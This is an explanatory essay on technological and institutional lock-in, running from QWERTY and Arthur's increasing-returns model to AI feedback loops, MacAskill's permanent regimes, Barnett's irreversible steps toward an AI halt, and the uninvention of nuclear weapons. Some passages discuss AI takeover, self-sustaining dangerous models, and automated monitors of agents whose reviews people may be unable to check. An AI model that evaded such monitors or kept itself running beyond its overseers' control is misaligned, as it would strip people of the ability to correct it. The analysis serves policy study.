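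In the model, reversal quickly becomes expensive. A subsidy of just over 0.5 units would persuade a type S buyer to choose B when A is five adoptions ahead, but the subsidy would have to be more than 48 units when A is 100 ahead. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep both technologies in use has to get the amount almost exactly right, because a small subsidy has no effect and a large one may drive out the leader instead.

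The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers value the technologies alike. A is worth 10 units to its first buyer and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 and gains 0.5. Everyone buys A. After 20 purchases, A is worth 12 units to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 18 if the same 20 people had bought it. No buyer made a mistake, because none had a reason to accept a worse product for the benefit of later buyers.

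Arthur kept the model simple by assuming that buyers can't wait and that no company cuts its prices to win them over. Arthur adds in the 1989 article that lock-in can become more likely if people choose partly by guessing what later buyers will do. But increasing returns may also run out. If each technology in the example stopped improving after three adoptions, its gain could never exceed 1.5 units, which is too little to change anyone's preference, so both would survive. An AI developer that gains little from its hundred-millionth user may therefore face competition for a long time, even if its first million users gave it a large advantage.

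### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is QWERTY, the English-language keyboard layout named after its first six letters. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. The metal bars that printed the letters tended to jam if a typist struck them in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873.

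QWERTY's position was not yet secure at the start of the 1880s, when David estimates there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon built typewriters without the bars that jammed. Some used a layout called "Ideal", whose middle row held ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

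David attributes the lock-in to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was designed for Remington's keyboard. Offices then got more value from a typewriter that trained typists could use, and typists got more value from their training when many offices had Remington's keyboard. As the system grew, it became cheaper for everyone in it. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David concludes that competition had standardised the industry too early and on "the wrong system".

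David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong choice came mostly from a later rival, the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that Dvorak's layout made typists so much faster that retraining them paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They argued that the Navy's experiment was badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in it. They also cited a 1956 test for the US government that found no case for retraining typists. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) describes how they later challenged the whole theory as well as the keyboard example.

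In their later work, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. Several of Arthur's historical examples help to show the difference.

| Degree | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early events decided the outcome, but it is no worse than the alternatives | Clock hands, which turn anticlockwise on a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral |
| Second | The outcome looks worse in hindsight, but nobody could have known at the time | Petrol cars, if steam cars would have been better after equal development |
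| Third | People knew of a better outcome and could have reached it at a cost worth paying, but didn't | QWERTY, if David is right about the Navy's results |

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but doubt that the third is, because somebody could profit from a known improvement that is worth more than it costs. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a large employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the gain. David answers that typists can leave and take their skills to another employer, so few firms had a reason to pay for the training. That explains some reluctance, but it hardly explains why firms would refuse an investment they could recover in ten days.

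They make a similar case about video recorders, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* cites as another market where the inferior product won. As Dr. Dobb's recounts their argument, Sony's Betamax format used a paperback-sized cassette that held one hour of recording, while the rival VHS format used a larger one that held two. When Sony reached two hours by slowing the tape, VHS reached four. The formats were otherwise nearly identical, and on this account buyers chose VHS because it could record a whole film.

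Experiments have so far favoured the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets in 2009 to see how often people would stay with an inferior product, and found no cases. But a laboratory market lasts only a few hours, and its participants have not spent years learning to use one product, as typists have. On the other side, Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) used probability tests to examine QWERTY's origins and found strong support for the view that specific historical circumstances shaped it. Both findings can be right, since a layout can owe its success to accidents and still be about as good as its rivals.

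The keyboard is therefore good evidence that early choices can last for a century after the reason for them has gone, but weak evidence that the result does much harm. For AI, the most worrying cases may be second-degree ones. Liebowitz and Margolis see no failure in these, since nobody at the time knew better. But the release example showed that a developer can be wrong to commit this year if it knows it will learn more from tests next year, because its ignorance is then a weaker excuse than if it had no prospect of learning.

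### Why rules can outlast products

The argument that harmful lock-in won't persist depends on someone being able to profit from ending it. In 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that politics mostly lacks this remedy, so institutions such as laws, agencies and welfare programmes are harder to dislodge than products.

People can't opt out of a law they dislike the way they can replace a keyboard. Changing the law requires many people to act together, and each has little reason to bother unless the others do. Meanwhile, people and companies arrange their affairs around the existing rules. Those who hold power under the rules can also use it to change the rules further in their favour, which a keyboard manufacturer can't do.

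Mistakes are also harder to notice in politics. A company with a bad product loses money, but a government has no comparable measure of whether a policy is working, and the policy's supporters and opponents can blame the results on different causes. Elected politicians may leave office before the long-term harms appear. Finally, the people who design institutions often make them hard to change, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority, because they want to bind their successors.

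Suppose a government requires licences for training powerful AI models. Within a few years, the licensed companies have hired compliance staff and an agency has built its procedures around the licence, so both would lose something if a better system replaced it. The companies may even come to value the licence because it keeps out smaller competitors. A better system also can't displace the licence by attracting customers, as a better product could.

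Pierson's contrast can be taken too far, because a legislature, unlike a market, can change a rule for everybody on the same day. That would solve the typists' problem of waiting for one another. Sweden did this in 1967, when all its drivers moved to the right-hand side of the road overnight. Laws may therefore be technically easy to reverse and still last, because the people who could reverse them have reasons not to. A voluntary company policy is less secure, as Anthropic showed when it removed its promise to pause.

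### Beliefs that return to their source

Arthur's buyers affect one another through what they buy. A similar process could affect what people believe. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns partly from what people write and which answers they prefer. People then draw on its answers when forming opinions, and developers use what those people write to train the next version. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could lock a whole population into false beliefs.

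In one model, each person in a group tries to estimate an unknown number by taking repeated measurements, which contain random errors. On their own, they would all gradually reach the right answer as the errors averaged out. But they also consult an AI system, which forms its own estimate by combining theirs.

The problem is that the same evidence is counted twice. A user treats the AI's answer as independent information, although it already includes the user's own earlier opinion. The user becomes more confident, the AI learns from this confidence, and it then gives every other user a more confident answer. Early measurement errors are fed back in the same way.

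Whether the errors fade or grow depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. Qiu and colleagues record this trust in a table, the trust matrix, where each entry is the weight one participant gives another's opinion. A 1 means treating that opinion as equally reliable to one's own, and a 0 means ignoring it. If an opinion passes through the whole table repeatedly, its weight eventually grows or shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time. This factor is called the spectral radius.

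If the spectral radius is below 1, old opinions fade and the group reaches the truth. If it is above 1, their weight grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady pace, so the new evidence soon makes almost no difference. In the second case, for one AI and its users, the probability that the group settles on the correct value is zero. The condition for this is:

```
number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1
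```

Multiplying 100 users by the two trust levels gives a product above 1 if both levels exceed 0.1. If both are 0.12, the product is 1.44, and an opinion has about six times its original weight after five trips round the loop. If both are 0.08, the product is 0.64, and the weight falls to about a tenth of the original. In all 15 simulations with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value.

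Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but it may be harder to meet than the example suggests. They acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and the same could apply to an AI system. If the AI divided its trust equally among 100 users, giving each 0.01, the product would equal the users' trust in the AI. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem also shows only that the group misses the exact value, so it would hold even if the group settled very close to that value.

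The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred copies of a small OpenAI model played people with views on subjects such as population decline, and another copy played an expert who secretly formed its opinion from theirs. After 200 rounds, the participants had converged near one end of the range of opinion on all four subjects. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the participants how much to trust the expert, and all of them were the same model.

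### What happened to real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with older ChatGPT models over about a year. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked like automated use, extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the data, and selected the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They then measured how varied these concepts were in the users' own messages.

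If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after the site switches to a version trained on newer human data. The researchers therefore looked for a sudden change in the trend on the date of each switch. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, would not cause one on that date.

The results were mixed. The variety of concepts related to values fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version switches with available data, although one of these results changed direction under a different measure. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, variety declined on all six measures after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

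Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why variety dropped. The study also measured only what people typed, which can differ from what they believed. For example, someone who finds that a new version summarises legal arguments well may use it mostly for that without changing any opinions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials, which would separate these explanations.

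They also name forces that work against lock-in. AI systems can gain abilities from sources other than human opinion, people check facts, and users find more varied uses for a capable model. In the formula, fact-checking would reduce the users' trust and might bring the product below 1. It is unknown how strong these forces are compared with the loop.

A related model suggests that an AI can slow a change of values without stopping it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, imagine that everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values and gently pulls them towards what it has learned. Since the assistant's picture is always somewhat out of date, it pulls users towards their past selves. If social conditions change at a steady rate, the delay before a user's values catch up is:

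```
delay = (α + λ) / (λ × w)
```

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly the user adapts without help. At the model's standard settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), users lag 40 steps behind, compared with 20 steps if the assistant has no influence. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps.

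A sudden change in conditions did more damage in their simulations. The values of strongly influenced users remained badly mismatched with the new conditions, and these users kept relying on their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them. The model assumes that people are better off when their values match their surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity, and in those cases slow adaptation could protect people.

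### Could values last for ever?

Keyboard layouts, laws and opinions can eventually change, because people die, rebel and invent things. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill considers what would happen if technology removed these sources of change.

People who think that the effects of almost any action eventually fade often make an exception for human extinction, which seems permanent. MacAskill replies that extinction is less special than it looks. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth if humans died out and most other mammals survived, and that aliens might settle this part of the universe in any case. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, so its value depends on whether humans would do better than their replacements. The same applies to an AI takeover, which would probably leave a civilisation of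 AI systems behind. Anyone who thinks such a takeover would be a lasting loss already accepts that events this century can affect how good the distant future is, as well as whether it has a civilisation at all.

MacAskill argues that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in one slot. He is answering the most natural objection to lock-in, which is that history has never stopped changing, even when empires, religions and moral codes seemed permanent to the people living under them.

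The comparison with a roulette ball shows only that constant motion can end. The ball stops because of friction, and the objector may doubt that history has anything similar. MacAskill's case therefore depends on the particular mechanisms he thinks could stop historical change.

Four of them would give people more control over the future:

- **AI-enforced institutions.** A dominant government could train an AI system to uphold a constitution, put it in charge of AI police and soldiers, and store copies in several places. If later versions began to interpret the constitution differently, officials could restart the original and ask it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify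 the other's systems.
- **Immortality.** Death has always removed rulers eventually. A digital copy of a ruler's mind would not age, and there could be many copies. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- **Designed successors.** Children often reject their parents' values, but people could choose the values of the AI systems that they build and perhaps those of their biological children. A dictator whose subjects were designed to be loyal would not need to watch them. Even without a dictator, one generation could fix its own moral mistakes in all the generations that followed.
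- **Self-modification.** People might become able to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could choose a certainty that no evidence would ever shake, along with a wish never to undo the choice.

The other three would remove disruptions. A civilisation that had invented nearly everything would face few surprises from new technology and could predict or manage most natural disasters. Concentrated power would end the competition between countries that has often forced rulers to change. MacAskill adds that people who seize such power are more likely than average to be cruel, and that they would never have to listen to critics.

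Finally, defence might become much easier than attack, so that whoever held a territory could keep it. MacAskill thinks this could happen once people settle other star systems. If it did, the first division of the stars might never change. He accepts that earlier advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

Some of these mechanisms require more than others. Immortal rulers and editable minds need technology that nobody has. An AI that enforces rules needs less, but its designers would have to give it exactly the right goal and keep that goal stable while it learned, and researchers can't yet do this reliably. A mistake could also be permanent, which might lock in something the designers didn't intend.

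MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, using squared distances from the average, so the typical distance (the standard deviation) would fall by less than a third. If the standard deviation is 30 points today, the variance is 900. Removing a third leaves a variance of 600 and a standard deviation of about 24.5 points. On his estimate, most of the uncertainty would therefore remain in 2100. The figure is his personal judgement, and he doesn't derive it from the mechanisms.

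### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime can lock itself in gradually, without starting with a plan to last forever. MacAskill suggests that a world government might be secure for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to escape Earth's gravity.

Whether such a regime lasts for ever depends on how quickly its risk of falling declines. MacAskill gives the lengths of the periods but not the risks. Suppose the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period. The table compares this with a regime whose risk stays at 10 per cent in every period.

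| Periods survived | Years since the start | Chance of lasting this long if the risk halves | Chance if the risk stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 30 | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| 3 | 70 | 83.4% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 310 | 81.8% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 81.3% | 34.9% |
| No limit | For ever | 81.3% | 0% |

If the regime's risk of falling halves with each period, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk per period stays constant, the regime is certain to fall eventually, but it has a better than even chance of surviving for 630 years because the periods keep getting longer.

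A regime can be certain to collapse eventually even if its risk of collapse declines in each period. This happens if the risk falls too slowly, for example if it is 10 per cent in the first period, then a half, a third and a quarter of that in the next three, and so on. It also happens if some danger keeps the risk from falling below a minimum, however small. The rulers might quarrel, for example, or their enforcement system might have an undiscovered fault.

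MacAskill argues that the mechanisms would remove these dangers one by one. That is plausible for old age and popular revolt, but harder to establish for faults in the mechanisms themselves. If there were a one-in-five chance that the risk would not decline as expected, the regime's chance of lasting for ever would fall from 81 to about 65 per cent.

The halving risk also depends on the rulers improving their position faster than their opponents do, and many rulers in history have failed to do this. MacAskill lists religious and political purges to show how often people try to entrench their beliefs. Some succeeded, such as the crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England, another of his examples, burned Protestants to restore Catholicism, but her successor, Elizabeth I,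 outlawed the Catholic Mass within a few years. Mary could not choose her successor's values, a limit that MacAskill expects technology to remove.

If the risk does halve, most of the danger to the regime comes early. Its total chance of ever falling is about 18.7 per cent, and 14.5 percentage points of that come in the first 30 years. A regime that has lasted 310 years has less than a 1 per cent chance of ever falling. Its opponents would therefore have to act while it still looked like an ordinary government that was secure for the next decade. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come even before the technology for permanent control exists, if an already entrenched group is still in power when the technology arrives.

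## Which AI decisions are hard to take back?

Most of the permanent regimes that MacAskill imagines need technology that nobody has yet. Governments could lose a more ordinary option much sooner, which is to slow or stop AI development if they come to think it too dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could remove this option, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

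These ratings are one author's judgement, and he doesn't define the grades by cost or time. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. *The Closing Window* argues only that governments should keep the ability to impose a halt, so someone who thinks a halt today would be a mistake could still accept most of the analysis.

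### Fifteen ways to lose the option

In the halt Barnett has in mind, an international agreement would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories made them, and restrict research that could make the limit useless. Each country would let the others check its compliance. People could keep using existing models.

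The agreement targets training because training a model is much easier to find than running one. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the finished weights can run it on a few. The fifteen developments fall into four groups, according to which part of the plan they would damage.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
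| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Chip monitoring that states can't trust |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI | Training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can keep itself running | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

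In the hardware group, governments can't monitor chips they can't find, and smugglers or uncooperative states may put many out of reach. New chips are easier to track because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. If states stopped trusting the monitoring, they could fall back on costlier methods, such as switching the chips off in front of foreign inspectors, which is presumably why Barnett calls this loss of trust reversible.

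A limit on training works only while dangerous models need a lot of computing power. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. It would take about 410 chips after five years if the requirement fell threefold each year, or about 28 after two years if it fell sixtyfold each year. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and the approach would probably fail if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

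In the third group, Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause large-scale harm, substantially help someone build a model that would, or be modified to do either. All three developments in this group get the worst rating.

Most of the reversible developments are in the political group. A government that refuses foreign inspections can change its mind, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. It would be harder to undo a whole society's dependence on AI or to rebuild diplomacy after a war between the United States and China.

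All five developments in the first column involve ideas or software, which people can copy. The grades aren't entirely consistent. A method for spreading training over many sites is also an idea, but Barnett rates it only as difficult, perhaps because governments could respond by monitoring smaller groups of chips. They could respond to better algorithms the same way, at least for a while.

### How one loss leads to another

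The analysis also records which developments could directly cause others and which would only make others worse. Eight of the other fourteen developments, including untracked chips, better algorithms and a refusal of inspections, could directly cause someone to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Training such a model could in turn lead to its release.

Because of these links, anyone who judged each development only by its own rating would worry too little about the reversible ones. A government that refuses inspections can later allow them, but that comes too late if a developer has already trained a dangerous model. Three of the four reversible developments lead, directly or through another development, to something that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. The fourth, the influence of AI companies, only worsens other problems in his analysis.

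Some of the links form a loop. If limits on research fail, algorithms improve faster, which makes a dangerous model easier to train. If that model can do AI research, limits on human researchers achieve even less.

Barnett doesn't estimate how likely any of these links is. If three links each had a 30 per cent chance, the whole chain would happen less than 3 per cent of the time, so a long chain isn't necessarily a serious danger.

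Barnett also accepts that none of the fifteen has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to tell whether a model could build dangerous successors by itself. He concludes that governments should act early, because a clear signal may arrive too late.

The measures he proposes would not stop any training run. Governments would find out where chips are and require new ones to report their location. They would keep chip-making equipment from spreading to countries unlikely to cooperate, and fund research on monitoring. Developers would have to report their models' abilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and the law would protect employees who exposed problems. The United States and China could start by exchanging information about data centres and the progress of their models.

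Barnett describes the costs as relatively small but doesn't estimate them, and at least one measure may have bigger drawbacks than it seems to. He suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also strengthen a few very large technology companies, and he lists the influence of AI companies among the dangers.

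### Publishing a model's weights

A developer can't recall published weights, because people can pass copies on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, the developer also permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users and repair weak safeguards.

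A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them whenever it likes. But withholding them delays an equally capable open model only until somebody else publishes one. Two organisations have estimated how long that takes. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January.

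AISI measured only hacking ability. It used 70 short tasks and a set of attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the simulated company attack it matched one from almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

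Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for hacking, from October, based on Z.ai's next model.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

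The figures show no clear trend, partly because the two organisations use different tests. The true lag may also be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later open model beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models.

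On any of these estimates, withholding the weights causes a delay of months rather than years. In the release example, publishing the weights in the bad case caused a loss of 60 units. Suppose that loss would build up evenly over five years, and another developer publishes an equally capable model after six months. Withholding the weights then avoids only 6 units, because the rest of the damage happens anyway. The benefits of publishing in the good case shrink too, since users could soon get them from the other model.

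AISI describes those few months of lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. But the repairs have to reach users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

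The length of the lag also depends on the companies that publish weights. Each can argue that holding back its own model would achieve little because another will appear soon, and each is right as long as the others keep publishing. Together they determine how long dangerous abilities stay behind a developer's safeguards, even though none of them ever decides this.

### Training a dangerous model

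In the earlier example of three decisions, the developer could delete its new model within a day. Barnett still rates training a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Both can be true because a developer that deletes its only copies can no longer use the model, but a rival government has no way to confirm the deletion.

The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, because they spread the work over thousands of chips and save the model at intervals. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

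Suppose a developer has agreed to delete a model, and a rival government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer has kept a secret copy. Inspectors would find such a copy only one time in five, so if they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 8.2 per cent. Now suppose the agreement is not to train a model, and the government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer has a hidden data centre large enough for training. Inspectors would find one nine times in ten, so a clean report would lower the chance to about 1.1 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why an agreement not to train a model is easier to trust than an agreement to delete one.

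Once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor other uses of chips as well as training, and even a few chips could matter. Barnett thinks this might still fail, because someone could have taken a copy of the model before the monitoring began.

How soon a developer might make this commitment depends heavily on what counts as a dangerous model. The definition includes any model that can substantially speed up the development of a more dangerous one. Barnett, who would let people keep using existing models, evidently thinks that those of mid-2026 could not do this. But there is no agreed test for this ability, and developers already use their models for much of their research, so a company could have a dangerous model without knowing it.

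### Delegating AI research

Anthropic has published the most useful figures on delegation, though it measured all of them itself. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a broader measure from September, covering research as well as code. Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under a person's supervision. It either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work. It did not work fully on its own in any area the company measured.

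Anthropic could switch Claude off tomorrow, but it would lose a lot of output. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI. If that estimate were right, a team of 100 that gave up the model would produce only as much as 25 people do with it. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller.

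That loss would begin on the first day, no matter how long the company had delegated. The loss of skills would be a separate problem, which would grow the longer the company delegated. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In separate research by Anthropic on its own engineers, some feared losing deep technical competence or becoming less able to supervise Claude.

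People at Anthropic still decide which problems to work on and which results to trust, so they practise this judgement every day. But new staff have usually learned it by doing simpler work first. They start with tasks someone else has specified, then work out how to reach goals they are given, and only later choose the goals themselves. If Claude does the simpler work, the company will need another way to train its next senior researchers.

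It would also have to rebuild its checks on new code. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so reviewing it as carefully would take eight times as long. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's work. An automated reviewer, also Claude, now reads every proposed change. In a test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

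People see even less of what the agents do while they work. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of these reach a person.

These checks may work well as long as Claude is trustworthy. If the company came to doubt Claude, it would also have to doubt the reviews Claude had done. It could use a rival's model to repeat them, but otherwise people would have to read the code themselves. If people had read a fifth of the code as it was written, the unread part after two years would amount to 1.6 years of output. Reading it at the same pace would take eight years, even if no more code were added.

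None of this shows that Anthropic has passed a point of no return. The company has measured how much work Claude does, but nobody has published a measure of how long its staff would take to resume that work. The change from less than 1 to 26 per cent took six months, so most of the people who used to do the work are probably still there and able to do it. That would be much less certain after five years.

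Delegating AI research to models can also remove one way for governments to restrict it. Barnett notes that only a fairly small number of people can advance the most capable models, so a government that wanted to restrict research could keep track of them. It could not keep track of thousands of copies of a model that had learned to do their jobs.

### Spreading chips and data centres

A decision to build a data centre can be reversible despite its high cost, even if the company can't recover all the money it spent. Economists call the unrecoverable part a sunk cost. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and could sell it for $4 billion, the other $6 billion is gone whatever the company does next. If running the data centre would earn only $3 billion more, the company should sell it.

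Sunk costs matter before anyone spends the money, as they did for the firm in Dixit and Pindyck's model, but not afterwards. A government considering a halt to AI development should therefore count the future benefits it would give up, but not the billions that companies have already spent.

Running a data centre is easy to reverse, judging by the four questions that place a decision on the scale of irreversibility. Its operator can switch it off quickly, and an inspector can confirm that it is off. Politics may make this harder, because investors who paid for the building expecting ever better models will oppose a halt. Barnett includes such investments in his account of society's growing dependence on AI.

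Chips are harder to take back once they have spread among many owners, although each chip costs far less than a data centre. Barnett writes that wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible, which is stronger than the "difficult" he uses in his ratings. Large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, but a small share elsewhere could still be enough for a large training run. If governments lost track of 2 per cent of 10 million advanced chips, the missing 200,000 would be twice the number needed for the largest training run in his estimate.

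A government that controlled new chip production could rely on untracked chips wearing out only if algorithms improved much more slowly than they have so far. Suppose a fifth of the untracked chips failed in a year and nobody could replace them. If algorithms became three times as efficient over the same year, the remaining chips could do 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times as much as the full stock could before, so the danger from them would still grow.

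### Can people uninvent a technology?

Mayhew and colleagues thought it virtually impossible to eliminate the knowledge behind a weapons programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) were more hopeful. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that if people stop designing nuclear weapons, and no new generation learns from the old designers, the weapons will have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the process.

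The argument depends on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of both. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge, such as an experienced designer's sense of what will work, has not been written down and perhaps cannot be.

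Both kinds mattered in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the project's physicists expected the main difficulty to be producing the uranium and plutonium. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

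Gusterson (2005) describes what happened to such skills after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons. Older scientists tried to train successors to maintain weapons they could not test, and even a new glue in an ageing bomb could alarm the design teams. But the laboratories kept their records and built computer simulations to replace the tests. The American case shows how hard it is to pass on tacit knowledge without practice, but it isn't an example of a country losing the ability to make the bomb.

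South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. International inspectors could compare its records of enriched uranium production with the amount that remained. South Africa kept that uranium and could presumably have built new bombs, so its disarmament has lasted mainly because later governments didn't want them. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as a state dismantles the whole network behind its weapons, including skills, institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons.

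Governments have abandoned other technologies, with mixed results. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the international ban that followed but secretly expanded its own programme. Inspectors would have struggled to find it because it needed no rare materials. Human cloning is a more encouraging case. Scientists have cloned sheep and monkeys, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban the practice, and there has never been much demand for it.

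These cases suggest four conditions that help people give up a technology. Training a frontier model meets some of them, but running a copied model meets almost none.

| Condition | Training a frontier model | Running a copied model |
|---|---|---|
| Essential skills fade without practice | Partly | Hardly at all |
| Production needs scarce materials or large plants | Yes, for now | No |
| Inspectors can count something physical | Yes, if they can find the chips | No |
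| People stop wanting it | Unlikely while it is profitable | Only if better models replace it |

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists enriched uranium or plutonium first among the things a country needs for a bomb, and no amount of knowledge can replace that material. Advanced chips play a similar part in training AI models, and so far only a few factories can make them. But a country that obtained a bomb's blueprints would still need the uranium or plutonium, whereas a person who obtains a model's weights has the trained model and needs only a few chips to run it.

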